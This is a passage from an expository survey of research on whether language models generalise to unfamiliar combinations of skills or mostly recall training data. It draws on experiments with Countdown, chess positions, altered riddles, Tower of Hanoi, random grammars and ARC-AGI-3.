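The calculation's most fragile assumption is that each passage shows only one set of five skills. A passage that uses ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 10^11 such passages could show 2.5 × 10^13 sets, about three times as many as exist. The argument then fails if topics are left out. If they are included, the corpus could still cover only 0.3 per cent of cases, but the figure rises to 19 per cent at twenty skills per passage. Twenty skills seems like a lot for 100 tokens, though the count depends on how finely skills are divided.

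The length of the list matters too. *Skill-Mix* used about 100 skills and 100 topics, which give only 7.5 × 10^9 cases, fewer than the number of passages. With a list this short, the argument depends on how rare the skills are. If each skill and each topic occurs independently in one passage in a hundred, a particular case occurs in one passage in 10^12 and is probably missing from the corpus. If each skill instead occurs in one passage in twenty, the corpus should contain the case about 300 times. Skills also cluster in real text, which makes some combinations much more common than independence would suggest.

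Even when the training data lacks an exact combination, it may contain similar ones. In the example with 1,000 skills, if each passage shows one random set of five, any given set shares four skills with about sixty passages on average, though mostly on other topics. Counting combinations therefore can't show how much an answer differs from the closest passage the model had seen.

The skills in *Skill-Mix* also combine loosely. A paragraph can contain a metaphor and a syllogism without either depending on the other's result. But in a calculation or a proof, each step has to use the previous step's result, and a model that can do every step separately can still fail to connect them.

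### Joining facts that never occur together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, asked why writing out intermediate steps helps a model when the steps add no new information about the world. They argue that training text is local, meaning that a document usually covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A question about the climate of France's capital is therefore easier for a model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris", because each half of the problem then resembles something in its training data.

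The same idea applies to probabilities. Suppose that some documents record whether it rained (A) and whether the river was high (B), while others record whether the river was high and whether a bridge closed (C). No document mentions both the rain and the bridge. If rain affects the bridge only through the river, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the river. Suppose the river is high after 80 per cent of rainy nights, and the bridge closes on 90 per cent of days when the river is high and 10 per cent of days when it isn't. After a rainy night, the chance that the bridge closes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

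A learner that tries to predict bridge closures directly from rain has no examples to use. Prystawski and colleagues found that models in this position tend to fall back on the overall frequency of the outcome. If it rains on a quarter of nights, and the river is high after 10 per cent of dry ones, the bridge closes on 32 per cent of all days. A model that falls back on this frequency would guess 32 per cent whether or not it had rained, although the documents contain enough information to work out that the probability after rain is 74 per cent.

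The researchers proved a version of this for a chain of variables in which training shows only neighbouring pairs. Under their assumptions, the direct estimate for two distant variables contains no information about how they are related, but an estimate that goes through the variables between them retains some. They then trained transformers on data from ten artificial worlds, each with 100 two-valued variables, some of which influenced others. The training data consisted of a million short samples, such as "X42=1" followed by the values of a few related variables. They kept 25 strongly related pairs from appearing together in training and tested the models on those pairs.

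Intermediate steps made the estimates more accurate, but only when the training samples came from local neighbourhoods. The models did almost as well when they chose their own intermediate variables as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Models that trained on local samples and used intermediate steps also needed much less training data than models trained on samples that showed all the variables at once.

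Joining facts in this way is reliable only if the data includes every fact that affects the answer, and it may not. If the council also closes the bridge in heavy rain, whatever the state of the river, the formula gives the wrong answer, and nothing in the documents would show the mistake.

### Few steps, many paths

To explain how models could learn long solutions, *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a path through a de Bruijn graph. Each point in the graph is a short stretch of recent text, and each connection is a token that can validly come next. This works if the next token depends only on the last few tokens, however long the solution has become.

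Such a graph can contain vastly more paths than connections. For example, a task with 20 stages and 10 options at each, where any option can follow any option from the stage before, has 19 × 100 = 1,900 connections but 10^20 paths. A learner that has seen every connection has seen all the parts of every path. The paper proves that if training examples are paths drawn at random, the number needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is on average at most the number of connections divided by ε. To cover 95 per cent of the paths in this example, 1,900 ÷ 0.05 = 38,000 training paths would be enough, or fewer than one in 10^15. The hardest connections to find are those that few paths use, so missing them leaves only a small fraction of paths uncovered.

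In experiments with small transformers, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of connections, as the theory predicted. In one case, a model trained on about one in 10^11 of the possible paths could reproduce more than 95 per cent of them. This used a generous criterion: a path counted as reproduced if the model gave it at least a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely. The models also gave reasonable probabilities to paths much longer than any in training.

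The advantage disappeared when the researchers divided each path into blocks and relabelled the tokens differently in each block, so that the same step looked different depending on where it occurred. The underlying structure was unchanged, but the transformers didn't find it. They needed about as many examples as if each relabelled step had to be learned separately. The equivalent for column addition would be a different set of ten digits for every column. A pupil who recognised that every column followed the same rules would still need only 200 entries, but one who didn't would need 4,000 to add twenty-digit numbers.

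Real solutions are fairly close to perfectly local. The researchers restricted two Alibaba models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to using only the question and their most recent text as they wrote. When that recent text was limited to less than a tenth of the average solution's length, both models kept at least 90 per cent of their normal accuracy on school mathematics problems and at least 80 per cent on harder competition problems. They kept at least 65 per cent on graduate-level science questions, so those solutions presumably depend more on much earlier text.

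Local steps have a cost as well. The researchers trained small models to solve equations, some of which restated the current equation after every operation. These models learned from fewer examples and were more accurate, but they were also easier to throw off course. When the researchers replaced about 30 per cent of the operations with random ones that left the answer unchanged, such a model gave 190 correct answers, compared with 428 from a model that never restated the equation. (Whether larger models' written steps really produce their answers is disputed, and the question returns with the mathematical cases.)

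### What reinforcement learning adds

The models described so far learned from examples of correct text. With reinforcement learning, a model can also try arrangements that no example showed it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines all the given numbers with any of the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

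Replacing the numbers in a solution with letters gives its pattern, such as A/B + C. There are 18 distinct patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. The researchers removed A/B + C from the training puzzles, together with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or turn into it once part of the calculation is done. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the remaining puzzles.

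Each pattern had ten test puzzles, and the model tried each puzzle 1,024 times. Before training, it correctly used the 15 missing patterns a total of 513 times on the puzzles that called for them. After training, it did so 30,934 times, although it was never rewarded for using any of these patterns during training. The gains were very uneven, with four of the 15 patterns making up about four-fifths of the later total and (A/B + C)/D going from 0 to just 21.

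The patterns were held out of the reinforcement learning, but they were not new to the model. Before this training, it had written (A − B)/C + D more than 11,000 times across all the test puzzles, but it solved the puzzle that called for that pattern in only 107 of those cases. The model mostly learned when to use an arrangement it could already write. That is a real improvement, because solving a puzzle requires choosing a pattern that fits, but it is weaker evidence for new combinations than the phrase "held-out patterns" suggests.

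The models also generalised to longer puzzles. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, the same model solved 68 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 per cent of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 tries. Its average accuracy per try was 36 and 10 per cent, respectively.

Some arrangements remained harder than others of the same length. To make 24 with 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), the model has to write "8 ÷" before the part in brackets, so it has to anticipate that the bracket will come to a third. On four-number puzzles, the small model's answers of this shape were correct 61 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for patterns that divide one pair of numbers by another. The researchers then had a model write the operation before both of its inputs, as in div(8, …), so that every shape required the same kind of anticipation. This removed most of the difference between patterns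 with the complicated part on the left and those with it on the right. Difficulty therefore depends on both the parts and the order in which the model has to write them.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a less encouraging result when they trained models on the parts alone. The tasks were operations on standard ways of storing data. In the simplest case, a model gets a list such as [1, 2, 3] and has to insert 4 at position 2 (counting from 0), which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. One group of models practised single operations like this, and another practised sequences of insertions and deletions, each applied to the list left by the one before.

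Models that practised sequences of operations got better at both sequences and single operations, while models that practised only single operations got better at those but improved little or not at all on sequences of them. The gap was widest in a task that required splitting a problem in two, solving both halves and merging the results. All the models could do the individual operations almost perfectly, but the whole-task scores of those trained only on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the task got longer.

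Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. A model that gets 95 per cent of steps right will complete a sequence of 20 only about 36 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent and it never corrects them. He and colleagues also proved a bound that identifies another cause:

P(failure on the whole task) ≤ C × (error rate on single operations)

C measures how well the single exercises cover the situations that come up in the middle of a long task. At best, C equals the number of steps, so an error rate of 1 per cent over 20 steps gives a bound of 20 per cent. If some situation is ten times rarer in the exercises than in the task, C can rise to 200, which puts the bound above 100 per cent, where it guarantees nothing. Single exercises never require choosing between two half-finished branches, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't show how well a model would make that choice.

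The Countdown model and the models trained on single operations both had the parts they needed, but only the Countdown model had practised combining parts, though in other patterns. This fits Lake and Baroni's 2023 result, in which practice at combining made the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and He and colleagues trained for only 30 updates to the weights. More training on single operations might have helped more.

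Both studies also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on answers or worked solutions, and in both the fine-tuned models did worse on problems longer than those in training. In Countdown, a model fine-tuned on correct answers solved 33 per cent of five-number puzzles at least once in 32 tries, about half the percentage solved by the model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Which combinations training must cover

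Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that, if practice on some combinations carries over to others, how many combinations a model needs to practice and which ones depend heavily on what counts as a new combination.

Researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. Some models learned to give only the final result, while others learned to write out the result of every step. In one version of the task, each function was a random table that replaced every letter with another. The models saw every table and most of the possible sequences in training, but were tested on sequences they had not seen. The models that gave only final results scored zero on sequences of every length from two to six, while those that wrote out the steps were almost perfect.

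With more ordinary functions, the models that gave only final results seemed to do much better. But applying these functions in a different order often gives the same result. Sorting the letters of "banana" and then picking the most frequent one gives "a", and so does picking the most frequent letter first and then sorting. A model trained on one order can answer questions about the other without combining anything, because it has already learned the overall function. Accuracy was between 70 and 80 per cent when every test sequence computed the same function as some training sequence, but fell almost to zero when Pruthi and colleagues separated the sequences so that none did.

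They conclude that a combination should count as new only if it produces a new overall function. By that standard, some earlier reports of compositional generalisation probably measured something easier. They found a similar effect in Llama3-8B, the model whose arithmetic the previous section described, on a test of predicting what computer programs output. Fine-tuning the model on some programs helped mainly with other programs that did the same job in a different way. (Real programs differ in many respects at once, so this part of the evidence is less certain.)

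Writing out the steps solved the problem of new functions, but these models still became less accurate when functions appeared in positions that had been rare in training, and accuracy fell further as the shift grew. The models had evidently learned something about where each function usually goes as well as what it does, so their versions of the functions were less abstract than they needed to be.

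Covering many combinations also helps more than repeating a few. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The evidence comes from images rather than language, but the researchers had complete control over the training data. They trained models to draw simple shapes in given colours and left out some of the combinations. When the training data contained 24 of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours, the models drew all eight missing combinations correctly.

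With the total number of images fixed, showing more combinations raised accuracy, even though the models then saw fewer examples of each. Adding images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. The number of colours each shape appeared with seemed to matter most. When shapes appeared with two colours on average, accuracy on missing combinations was about 40 per cent, and with six or more it was 100 per cent. The SCAN networks' trouble with "jump", which they had seen in only one command, looks like an extreme case of the same effect.

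Countdown gave a similar result. When Park and colleagues trained a model on a random half of the patterns, it eventually produced more than 95 per cent of all the patterns. When they used only 30 per cent, the model learned only to format its answers correctly in two of the three training runs.

Wide coverage was not always enough. Even at 75 per cent coverage, models that had to draw a given number of a given shape got the shape right in only 10 per cent of the missing combinations. Most of their images contained touching objects, which the automatic scoring counted as one, so their true accuracy may be higher.

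### New arrangements and new parts

When the training data lacked a part rather than a combination of parts, the image models did well only if that part fell within the range they had trained on. Sethi and colleagues trained models to draw circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels. Accuracy was 97 per cent on sizes between the training sizes, such as 12.5, but 52 per cent on sizes outside the range, and the models consistently failed from 27 pixels upwards. Increasing the training set from 10,000 images to 80,000 made no clear difference.

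Another set of models learned to draw circles of a given size at a given position, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives their accuracy after training on 75 per cent of the combinations of size and position.

| What was new in the test | Size correct | Position correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the combination | 99.7% | 100% |
| A size outside the training range | 21.8% | 100% |
| A position outside the training range | 8.9% | 3.7% |

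The models had almost no trouble with a new pairing of a familiar size and a familiar position. When the size was unfamiliar, they mostly got it wrong but still put the circle in the right place. When the position was unfamiliar, they got the size wrong too, even if the size was familiar, so the two parts weren't fully independent.

Rotation was a partial exception. The researchers trained ten models on arrows whose directions left out a quarter of the circle, and four of the ten could draw the missing angles accurately. They had given the models each angle as its sine and cosine, the same coordinates the modular addition network used for its dials. In that form, the missing angles lie between familiar ones at either end of the gap. When the researchers presented the angle differently, average accuracy on the missing directions fell from 68 per cent to 38 per cent or less. So whether a value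 is outside the training data depends partly on how the model represents it, as it did with the long sums in the first section.

Language models show a similar weakness when they lack a skill. In a study by He and colleagues, a model practised building binary search trees, which keep numbers in order by placing smaller ones to the left and larger ones to the right. The researchers then tested it on k-d trees, which do the same for points on a plane by splitting them one coordinate at a time. The model had not practised that operation, and its earlier training helped only slightly, whereas training directly on k-d trees helped a great deal. The earlier training also helped only modestly when the researchers presented the original task as a story about patients booking appointments, which required the new skill of recognising a familiar problem in unfamiliar words.

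These results suggest that models handle new arrangements of familiar parts more easily than new parts, provided that training included practice at arranging and showed each part in enough different settings. The distinction is not always sharp. Splitting points by one coordinate mostly involves comparing numbers, which the model already did when it built search trees, so someone describing the task in finer detail could call the "new" skill a new arrangement of an old one. Even so, the model gained little. The parts that matter are those the model has learned to use separately, and even a detailed description of the task doesn't reveal which those are.

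## How accuracy changes on unfamiliar problems

In most of the experiments in the previous section, the researchers chose the training data, so they knew which combinations were new. Outsiders can't tell which problems are new to the large commercial models, because the companies don't publish the training data. They can instead compare a model's accuracy on two sets of problems that follow the same rule, one of a kind that people often write about and one of a kind that they hardly ever do.

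### Keeping the rule and changing the familiarity

Addition in base 9 is a simple example. Base 9 has no digit 9, and you carry when a column reaches nine. To add 47 and 85, you start with 7 and 5, which make twelve, or one nine and three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 4, 8 and the carried 1 make thirteen, or one nine and four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1. The answer is 143, whereas in base 10 it would be 132. The method is the familiar column procedure with one number changed, but base-9 sums are rare in writing.

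Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this test in *Reasoning or Reciting?* GPT-4 was nearly always right in base 10 and much less often right in base 9, though still far better than chance. They found the same pattern in other tasks with one convention changed. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made a smaller change, using templates to vary the names and numbers in school word problems while keeping the reasoning the same. Accuracy fell when the numbers changed, and by up to 65 per cent when they added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

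If accuracy stays the same, the model's procedure probably doesn't depend on whatever the testers changed. A fall is harder to interpret, because the procedure may work only on familiar cases, or the unfamiliar problems may be harder, as base 9 probably is for people who learned to add in base 10. A fall also doesn't show that the model had only memorised answers. The 200-entry addition table in the first section is an abstraction, but it fails in base 9, where 7 and 5 give a different digit.

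Both tests are now public, which makes good scores on them harder to interpret too. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish between having seen the test questions and having seen many questions of the same type. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have to work out the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by following a familiar pattern. Models have also improved greatly. Quanta Magazine notes that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year. More recent familiarity tests therefore use other material, and some generate unpublished cases.

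### Chess positions that no game would reach

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, chose chess because its rules are the same in every position and because databases show which positions players often reach. They made three sets of 500 positions:

- The familiar set consists of opening positions that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
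- For the second set, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position. The researchers discarded any result that was in the database, so these positions are new but still look like the early part of a game.
- For the third set, a program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The positions are valid, but a real game would almost never reach them, and in some cases could not.

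Each model received a chess position as a line of text in standard notation and had to recommend the best move and briefly justify it. Most runs used the lowest reasoning setting, so the models wrote little or no chain of thought. The table shows how often they proposed an illegal move.

| Model and setting | Familiar openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
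| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(Each answer gave the move in two notations. The GPT-5 rows use a different one from the other rows, so small differences between models mean little.)

The researchers also measured move quality by having a strong chess program evaluate the position before and after each move. The drop in evaluation was the move's loss, measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned that value to illegal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 11.7 centipawns per move in familiar positions, which is very good play. In random positions it lost an average of 298.8, about the value of a knight or bishop.

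Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves better evidence than the weak ones, because anyone can find it harder to choose a good move in a strange position. Their comparison with Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess network that learned by playing against itself, supports this. Leela never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 centipawns in one set to 53.7 in another. So the sets probably differ in difficulty, or in how much a mistake worsens the position, as well as in familiarity. But checking whether a move is legal can be done by a fixed procedure, without judgement. A player who knows the rules might need more time on a strange board but shouldn't start breaking them.

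However, the random positions also differ from the familiar ones in how often the player to move is in check, meaning that the king is under attack and the next move must deal with it. This is true of 54 per cent of the random positions but only two of the 500 familiar ones. A player in check has few legal moves, so a model that moves each piece correctly but overlooks check would almost always make legal moves in the familiar positions and often make illegal ones in the random positions. In one example, White is in check and the best reply is to move the king. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ignored the check and made a capture with a knight. With moderate reasoning, it made a legal move that effectively lost the game.

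Depending on the model, between 57 and 97 per cent of the illegal moves in the random set came in positions where the model was in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in about 22 per cent of those positions and in only about 1 per cent of the other random positions. These errors are still failures to apply a fixed rule, but the familiar set hardly tested that rule, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the difference between the sets.

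The second set gives a cleaner comparison because only 17 of its positions involve check, so check can explain at most 3.4 percentage points of any model's illegal-move rate. Claude Opus 4.6 made illegal moves in 17.0 per cent of these positions, compared with 2.2 per cent in familiar openings, so most of the increase must have another cause. This is good evidence that when the model answers almost immediately, its ability to follow the rules depends partly on familiar arrangements of pieces. But GPT-5 made no illegal moves in this set when it could reason at moderate length.

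The size of the effect depends on other details of the set-up. The researchers limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens. In 200 of the random positions, Claude reached that limit after starting to reason in ordinary text, which the instructions didn't allow. The researchers counted any such answer without a legal move as illegal. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves from 72.0 to 54.3 per cent. The notation may also have caused errors, since a model may split the text for a strange position into unusual tokens, which makes the board harder to reconstruct.

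No people took the test, but Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks on boards that used unfamiliar letters for the pieces. Both groups were slower than with the usual symbols but made errors less than 1 per cent of the time. This suggests that people would follow the rules in strange positions, but looking for checks is much simpler than choosing a move.

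Pleiss and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's loss was about 16 times higher in random positions than in familiar ones. With moderate reasoning it was about 25 times higher, even though the model wrote roughly five times as much text for the random positions. But the ratio rose largely because the loss in familiar positions was approaching zero. The absolute improvement was much greater in random positions, where GPT-5's rate of illegal moves fell from 65.0 to 12.4 per cent. It is hard to see which stored positions the extra text could have helped the model recall. It seems more likely that the model had learned the rules in a fairly general form but needed intermediate steps to apply them to unfamiliar positions.

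The study also found that progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to GPT-5 was slowing, particularly in random positions. That comparison used minimal reasoning throughout, so it leaves out the improvement from reasoning.

### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did include people. It also partly avoids the problem of difficulty, because its unfamiliar questions are easier than the familiar ones. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. The altered version has him ride out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers made 30 such pairs by changing a few words in each riddle.

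Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each, three of each kind. The average accuracies were:

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8 per cent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. People tended to err in the other direction. When they got a genuine riddle wrong, it was most often because they had taken it literally. (How people fail on other kinds of problem is the subject of a later section.)

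To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them, but this is weak evidence by itself, since a more capable model might be better at both. Comparing each riddle with its altered version gives stronger evidence, because greater ability alone would have helped with both versions. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly.

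This is probably the clearest evidence in this section for Kambhampati's approximate retrieval. A question resembles a stored one, and the model gives the stored answer even though a changed word has made it wrong. But retrieval may not explain all the errors, because there were some riddles that none of the models could reproduce. A model may also have learned that questions like "How is this possible?" usually call for a trick. That rule would be an abstraction applied too widely, since it ignores what a particular question is about. The wording also suggests that there is something to explain, which could mislead anyone, although four out of five answers from people were correct.

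A model that has memorised a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro could reproduce as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it answered 86 per cent of the altered ones correctly, while Claude answered 35 per cent. Gemini almost always took the altered questions literally. The other eight models all answered fewer than 60 per cent correctly, so the average of 50.7 per cent doesn't reflect Gemini's performance. The study doesn't explain why Gemini did better.

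Fascendini and colleagues report that no model ran in an extended reasoning mode. Each had to give one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation, whereas the people had unlimited time. More reasoning greatly reduced mistakes on the chess positions, and it might do the same here, since checking the days of the week takes only a step or two. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models would perform with reasoning switched on.

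### Small models with known training data

Neither study could establish what the models had seen in training. Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University removed this uncertainty in 2025 by training a model from scratch. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the tasks were simple changes to strings of letters. One operation shifted each letter a fixed distance through the alphabet, so A might become N. Another rotated the letters within the word, so APPLE became EAPPL. The model learned to write out its steps, and the researchers then changed one thing at a time.

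The researchers called the model's reasoning a "brittle mirage". The model failed when the test required an operation that was not in its training data. After training on four-letter words, it did badly on words of three or five letters, and sometimes added or removed letters to get back to four. Putting a few meaningless symbols before the word also disrupted it.

The design shows exactly how each test differed from the training data, which the chess and riddle studies could only estimate. But the training was so narrow that some failures were almost inevitable. Every word the model had seen was four letters long, so "move the last letter to the front" and "move the fourth letter to the front" fitted its data equally well but give different results on longer words. Similarly, the two-digit sums in the first section don't determine what happens in a third column.

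The experiment is good evidence that writing out steps doesn't by itself produce a general procedure. It doesn't show whether larger models have learned one from richer data. Their training text includes words and problems of many lengths, and the previous section showed how much such variety helps. The researchers also reported that a version of Gemini, a commercial model, correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year. The Decoder's writer found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same question correctly.

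### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study in this debate, varied the length of the problems, although its critics and defenders often discuss it as a test of novelty. The Apple study tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to help, and can move only one disk at a time and never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

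The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks but almost never succeeded with eight or more. Near the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models started to write less as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of space left. Giving them the algorithm made no difference. On one ten-disk puzzle, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with twelve disks it failed before the fiftieth move. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills.

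*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised several objections, including one about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple had counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. That was a plain mistake, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair version, which takes 11 moves to solve.

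Lawsen also argued that the models stopped because the answers were too long, and one model had written that it was stopping for that reason. But by his estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and Claude had 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the limit would only matter from about 12 or 13 disks, and suggests that the models misjudged how much space they had.

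Another explanation is that small errors accumulate. At 99.99 per cent accuracy per token, a model would get 10,000 tokens all correct only 37 per cent of the time. This matters for the longest puzzles but doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 97 per cent of the time should, at the same error rate per move, complete the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle about 78 per cent of the time. The models Apple tested hardly ever did, so they must have become less reliable on each move as the puzzle grew, or changed their approach.

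In a small test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He takes this as evidence that the models understood the solution. It is weak evidence about novelty, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the models must have seen that program many times. But it helps explain why Apple's hint made no difference, since the models already had the algorithm and struggled to carry it out move by move.

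Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out answer length as a cause, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position each time. It still started failing at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth legally.

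Results on River Crossing changed greatly once the researchers used only solvable versions. Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. With room for four, a simple routine works. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back and takes the next pair over. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings without separating anyone from their partner. With room for three, the player has to search for one of very few workable sequences.

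Gemini solved versions of River Crossing with 100 pairs, which are surely rare on the web. This counts against the suggestion by Apple's researchers that models did badly at the puzzle because large versions are rare there. For Gemini, at least, it mattered more whether a short routine could solve the puzzle. Familiarity could still have affected the results in Apple's study, which used different models, but the study's design can't separate familiarity from difficulty.

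Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no data in the article and has an obvious interest in the matter, though he said the results would be interesting to revisit. Kambhampati thinks the Apple study exposed a limit on how far a model can follow steps of the kind it trained on, which he calls the "inference horizon". In his view, newer models can follow such steps further but mostly still haven't learned the algorithm.

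If Bubeck is right, the accuracy of current models should not collapse suddenly at any puzzle length that fits in the space available. If Kambhampati is right, it should still collapse on longer puzzles. Apple's puzzles could test this on a current model if the model had to write out the moves itself instead of running a program.

### New rules in every problem

The Tower of Hanoi is a familiar puzzle that becomes unfamiliar only in its length. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, used a task in which the rules are new every time. They generated 200 random grammars, or sets of rules for building strings of symbols, and asked models whether a particular string followed from the rules. For example:

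- S becomes A B
- A becomes C D, and B becomes E F
- C, D, E and F become t43, t51, t66 and t72

These rules produce the string "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". There are so many possible grammars that the one a model is given was almost certainly not in its training data. All the problems are therefore equally unfamiliar, at least in their specific rules, and the researchers varied only the problems' size.

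Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings, so new rules alone did not defeat them. On the larger grammars, all eight models, including OpenAI's o3, did little better than guessing. That may seem to support the sceptics, but these problems also require vastly more work. The researchers estimate that a model needs to write a number of steps that grows at least as fast as

*G* × *L*^1.7

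where *G* is the number of rules and *L* is the length of the string. By this measure, going from 10 rules and a string of 5 symbols to 500 rules and a string of 50 increases the number of steps about 2,500 times. The models' chains of thought didn't grow to match and sometimes got shorter. On small problems, the models usually found an algorithm and followed it. On large ones, they increasingly guessed or relied on rough and incorrect rules.

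The tests date from April and May 2025. Like the Apple study, they show models abandoning a method they could use on smaller cases. Every grammar was new, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference between small and large ones. A model that fails on a long new problem may therefore have the right abstraction but stop applying it, which is a different fault from having only a stored answer. The altered riddles show reliance on stored answers more clearly, because they are short and need very few steps.

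### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Unlike the grammar test, ARC-AGI-3 does not give the model the rules. The test, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small environments that resemble video games. The player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what the goal is. People can solve all the environments.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models at release, 0.50 per cent. The same model made many illegal moves in the random chess positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite scores below 1 per cent on this test as part of their evidence that models have persistent trouble generalising.

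That evidence is out of date. The foundation reported a score of 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model. The foundation does not publish the environments used for these results, so a model can't simply reproduce a solution it has read. The low scores in March were therefore not caused by a fixed limit on what language models can do in environments they haven't seen.

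GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's access to its earlier attempts. The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies, and the higher one comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. Both runs used the same model weights, so much of the remaining gap must come from how well the system keeps track of what it has already learned. This resembles the grammar and Hanoi results, where the models also had trouble sustaining a long piece of work.

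The rise is weaker evidence of how the model copes with novelty of every kind. An environment can have new rules and goals but still be of a familiar type. By September the format had been public for six months, and developers could have trained models on similar games. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this kind of training, on many questions like those in the test, from training on the test questions themselves. A model that had practised exploring a thousand invented games might do well on the next one by using general habits, such as trying each action once and noting what changes. Those habits would be abstractions in the sense used here, and using them successfully in an unseen game would be real generalisation. But the result would not show how the model would do in a format that nobody had prepared it for. The March scores may come closer to measuring that for the models of the time.

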